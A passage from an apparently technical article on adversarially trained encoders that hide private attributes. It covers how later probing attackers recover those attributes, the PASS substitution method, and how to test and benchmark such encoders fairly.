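In the first row, A was right 49.0% of the time on the final encoder. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The new classifier was no larger than A, but it had the advantage of learning against a fixed encoder. The impossibility results do not explain the leak either, because they do not force any leakage when Y and S are unrelated.

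Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen A by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, compared with 300 for the attacker, by raising its weight, and by training several adversaries at once from different starting values. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. At weights above 5, the network no longer learned the main task.

### Attacks on methods from 2025 and 2026

These results are old, but the failure has persisted in later methods, although they use larger networks and more elaborate objectives. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran what they call a probing attack against six adversarially trained methods for hiding private attributes. The attacker passes labelled records through the finished encoder, collects the outputs, and trains a new classifier on them. The attacker doesn't need to know how the encoder works.

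They reported a normalised accuracy gain, which is 0% if a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value, and 100% if it does as well as a classifier trained on the original data. For example, if guessing is right 60% of the time and a classifier trained on the original data is always right, an accuracy of 80% is a gain of 50%. The data were sensor recordings of people's movements, the task was to recognise the activity, and the private attributes were gender and identity. The table covers four of the six methods and gives the gain for each method's own adversary, then for the later attacker.

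| Method | Gender: own adversary | Gender: later attacker | Identity: own adversary | Identity: later attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

GAP is the generative adversarial privacy method of Huang, Kairouz and colleagues. Of the four methods in the table, BDQ looked worst during training but leaked least afterwards. BDQ trains E to make A uncertain rather than wrong, so its result fits the argument for the entropy objective, though its results varied widely between runs. On face photos, the methods had to hide gender while preserving smiling and youth, and the later attacker's gain was between 83% and 99.9% for all six methods.

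Klein and Nabi's focal entropy refines the entropy objective for attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. Their encoder produces two representations, one for the task and one meant to hold the private information, and they discard the second after training. For each photo, they divide the possible identities into a few similar ones and the rest. Training aims to make A assign equal probabilities within each group, so that the hardest distinctions get more weight.

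On the CelebA photos, which show 10,177 celebrities, a later classifier identified the person 75.1% of the time when E had trained without adversaries, 6.1% with ordinary entropy and less than 1% with focal entropy. With both kinds of entropy, accuracy was 90% on the facial attributes E was meant to keep. Doubling the classifier's size raised its accuracy only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The drop from 75.1% is large, but 0.9% is still at least nine times the chance level that Klein and Nabi give, and both classifiers belong to the same family.

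A simple attacker can be enough to detect the failure. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the age of mice from gene activity. The network was trained against an adversary to hide each animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the source study. The adversary was a multi-layer network that took five steps for every two of the encoder's adversarial steps. Its loss rose and then settled, as it would if the training had succeeded.

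A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as α rose, though not steadily. Some of this leakage may be unavoidable, since tissue or study can be associated with age. But the linear classifier found information that a deeper adversary could apparently no longer detect, so a large, frequently updated adversary does not guarantee that E has hidden even simple patterns.

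### Substituting one record for another

Chen and colleagues concluded that the adversary is the weak point and built PASS without one. PASS starts with a list of 4,096 records drawn at random from the training data. For each new record, it releases a record from the list instead. A network maps the new record to a vector, and each record on the list has its own vector. The chance of choosing a listed record rises steeply with the cosine similarity between its vector and the new record's. A candidate whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen.

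Training adjusts these probabilities with three goals:

- The substitutes for each private group should be spread widely over the list.
- A substitute should have the same useful label as the original.
- Each record should have few likely substitutes, so that other features survive.

For example, PASS could replace a photo of any smiling person with a photo of a smiling man or a smiling woman, with equal probability. The released photo then shows whether the person smiles but not their sex.

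PASS avoids the obstacle that led researchers to use an adversary, which is that nobody has a formula for the probabilities of a deep network's outputs. Here there are only 4,096 possible outputs, and the network computes the probability of each. If Z is the released record, the leakage is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) ≤ ln 4,096 − H(Z|S)

where H(Z|S) is the average entropy of Z within a private group. Spreading each group's substitutes over the list raises H(Z|S) and so lowers this upper limit. An adversary's loss, by contrast, gives only a lower bound.

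Against the probing attack on the movement data, PASS had a gain of 0% for both gender and identity. Its gain for activity was 98.1%, higher than that of any adversarial method. On the face photos, its gain was 4.9% for gender and 98.3% for smiling, but only 78.6% for youth and 58.1% for attractiveness, two features it had not been set up to keep. The adversarial methods that kept more of these two features hardly hid gender at all.

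The data PASS releases are real training records. PASS protects the attributes of the person who submits a record, but it publishes the data of the people on the list, who need to give consent or be protected in some other way.

### Why a GAN can stop early and an encoder cannot

Pittaluga and colleagues observe that people who train GANs rarely reach an equilibrium, or even look for one. They do not need one, because they use a GAN for its images, which they can judge when training stops. They then discard D, so no opponent goes on learning. It is therefore encouraging that GANs made good images without being at an equilibrium in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments.

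The utility and privacy game produces a claim about how opponents will do against the encoder E. Once E's owner releases it or its outputs, E stops changing, but anyone can keep training an attacker against it. In game terms, E moves first and the attacker responds. E's privacy therefore depends on the attacker's best response to the frozen encoder, while the training log records only how E did against the adversary it had at the time.

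The same experiment therefore means different things in the two games. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminator separated real from generated images perfectly without making the images any worse, but a frozen encoder has failed at its purpose when a new classifier recovers S from its output.

### How to test an encoder

A sound test gives the attacker every advantage that a real one might have:

1. Freeze the encoder.
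2. Encode labelled records that played no part in its training, and keep some of them for the final score.
3. Train several new classifiers on the rest from scratch, including a simple one, one with the same design as A, and larger ones of other kinds.
4. Try several learning rates. Train each classifier until its accuracy on validation data stops rising, lower the learning rate, and continue until it stops again.
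5. Report the accuracy of the best attacker, next to what an attacker could achieve without Z.

The fourth step can take a long time. Pittaluga and colleagues' classifiers passed 90% on the original photos within 20,000 steps, but took 1 million to 4.5 million steps to level off on the encoded ones. A test of ordinary length would have stopped while the attacker was still improving.

Stronger attackers sometimes recover more private information, as the larger one did in Klein and Nabi's test. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) studied image features sent over a noisy channel. The task was to detect smiling, and the private attribute was gender. The researchers attacked the features with a nonlinear classifier of fixed size and with a larger, adaptive one.

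Protection also needs to hold against other kinds of attacker. *TrustCLIP* (2026) describes a method that alters image features to prevent anyone from reconstructing the image from them. Its frozen features withstood two reconstruction methods not used in training. One was a larger version of the original attacker, trained only on unprotected features, and it recovered less than an attacker adapted to the protected ones. This result is weak reassurance, because a real attacker can adapt too.

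The simpler the test, the more remaining information it can miss. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) added a linear layer to pretrained image networks and trained it against a linear adversary to remove traces of image compression. The layer also made other details, such as the camera used, harder to predict. The paper measured this only with linear classifiers. That suits its aim of stopping such traces from distorting object recognition, but it would not support a claim about privacy.

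### What to compare the attacker with

Chance is often the wrong benchmark for an attacker's accuracy. Roy and Boddeti used CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five. The task is to predict the group, and the kind is private. They give 1%, or chance, as the ideal attacker accuracy, but anyone who knows the group can guess the kind correctly 20% of the time. Klein and Nabi's encoder predicts the group correctly 82% of the time, and the attacker finds the kind 16% of the time. Guessing at random within the predicted group would also succeed about 16% of the time (0.82 × 0.2). So although the attacker does far better than chance, the encoder leaks almost nothing about the kind beyond what its group prediction reveals.

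Eid and colleagues compare the attacker with a label-only floor, the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the true task label. In their face data the floor is 58.0%, because smiling is related to gender. Their encoder erases gender with LEACE and refits the eraser every five epochs, since an encoder trained against a fixed eraser can learn to move gender information into directions the eraser misses. An attacker trained afterward was right 54.8% of the time, below the floor, and they conclude that the features reveal no more about gender than the prediction about smiling does.

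A result below the floor also suggests that the attacker did not learn well. A second attacker, given only the model's prediction about smiling, was right 57.4% of the time. The features determine that prediction, so the best attacker with access to the features must do at least as well, apart from sampling error. The 54.8% therefore partly reflects how well the first attacker learned.

Running the same attack on an unprotected encoder helps to calibrate the attack. The attacker reached about 56.9%, still below the floor, so either a network trained to detect smiling carries little information about gender or the attacker was too weak to find it. The attack did work on an encoder trained with gradient reversal, reaching 70.6%, so in this experiment adversarial training left gender easier to recover than no protection did.

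Small differences can also be noise. With 5,000 test photos and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a single result of 51% is compatible with guessing.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that Z leaks S. Z may still leak S when an attack fails, because a different attacker, or the same one with more data or training, might recover it. Klein and Nabi state that no test can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker.

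E's output Z can determine S completely even when A cannot predict S from it. Suppose S is a fair bit and Z consists of two bits: a random bit r, and a second bit that equals r when S = 0 and differs from it when S = 1. Each bit on its own is a fair coin flip whatever S is, so the average Z is the same for both values of S. By the LEACE theorem, no linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can then beat a constant guess, but a classifier that compares the two bits is always right. If E spreads S over twenty bits in the same way, a classifier that ignores any one of them can only guess. Ordinary training might never produce exactly such a code, but it does reward E for encoding S in any form that A fails to detect.

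The test also covers only the attacks the tester tried. A real attacker may have more labelled records, know the person's Y from another source, or want to infer a different attribute.

Methods that train without an adversary often depend on the same test. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) trains one branch of a network on the task and another on the sensitive attribute, and adds random noise to the second branch before combining them. Nothing adds noise to the task branch, so other terms in the loss must remove any sensitive information there. Tang and colleagues note that exact independence between Z and S is hard to verify in practice, so researchers measure an attacker's accuracy instead.

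Searching for the best attacker is unnecessary when a method's output probabilities are known. If an encoder flips a known bit with a fixed probability, or substitutes records from a short list as PASS does, its owner can calculate p(S|Z) for a large labelled dataset, and from that the accuracy of the best possible attacker on that population.
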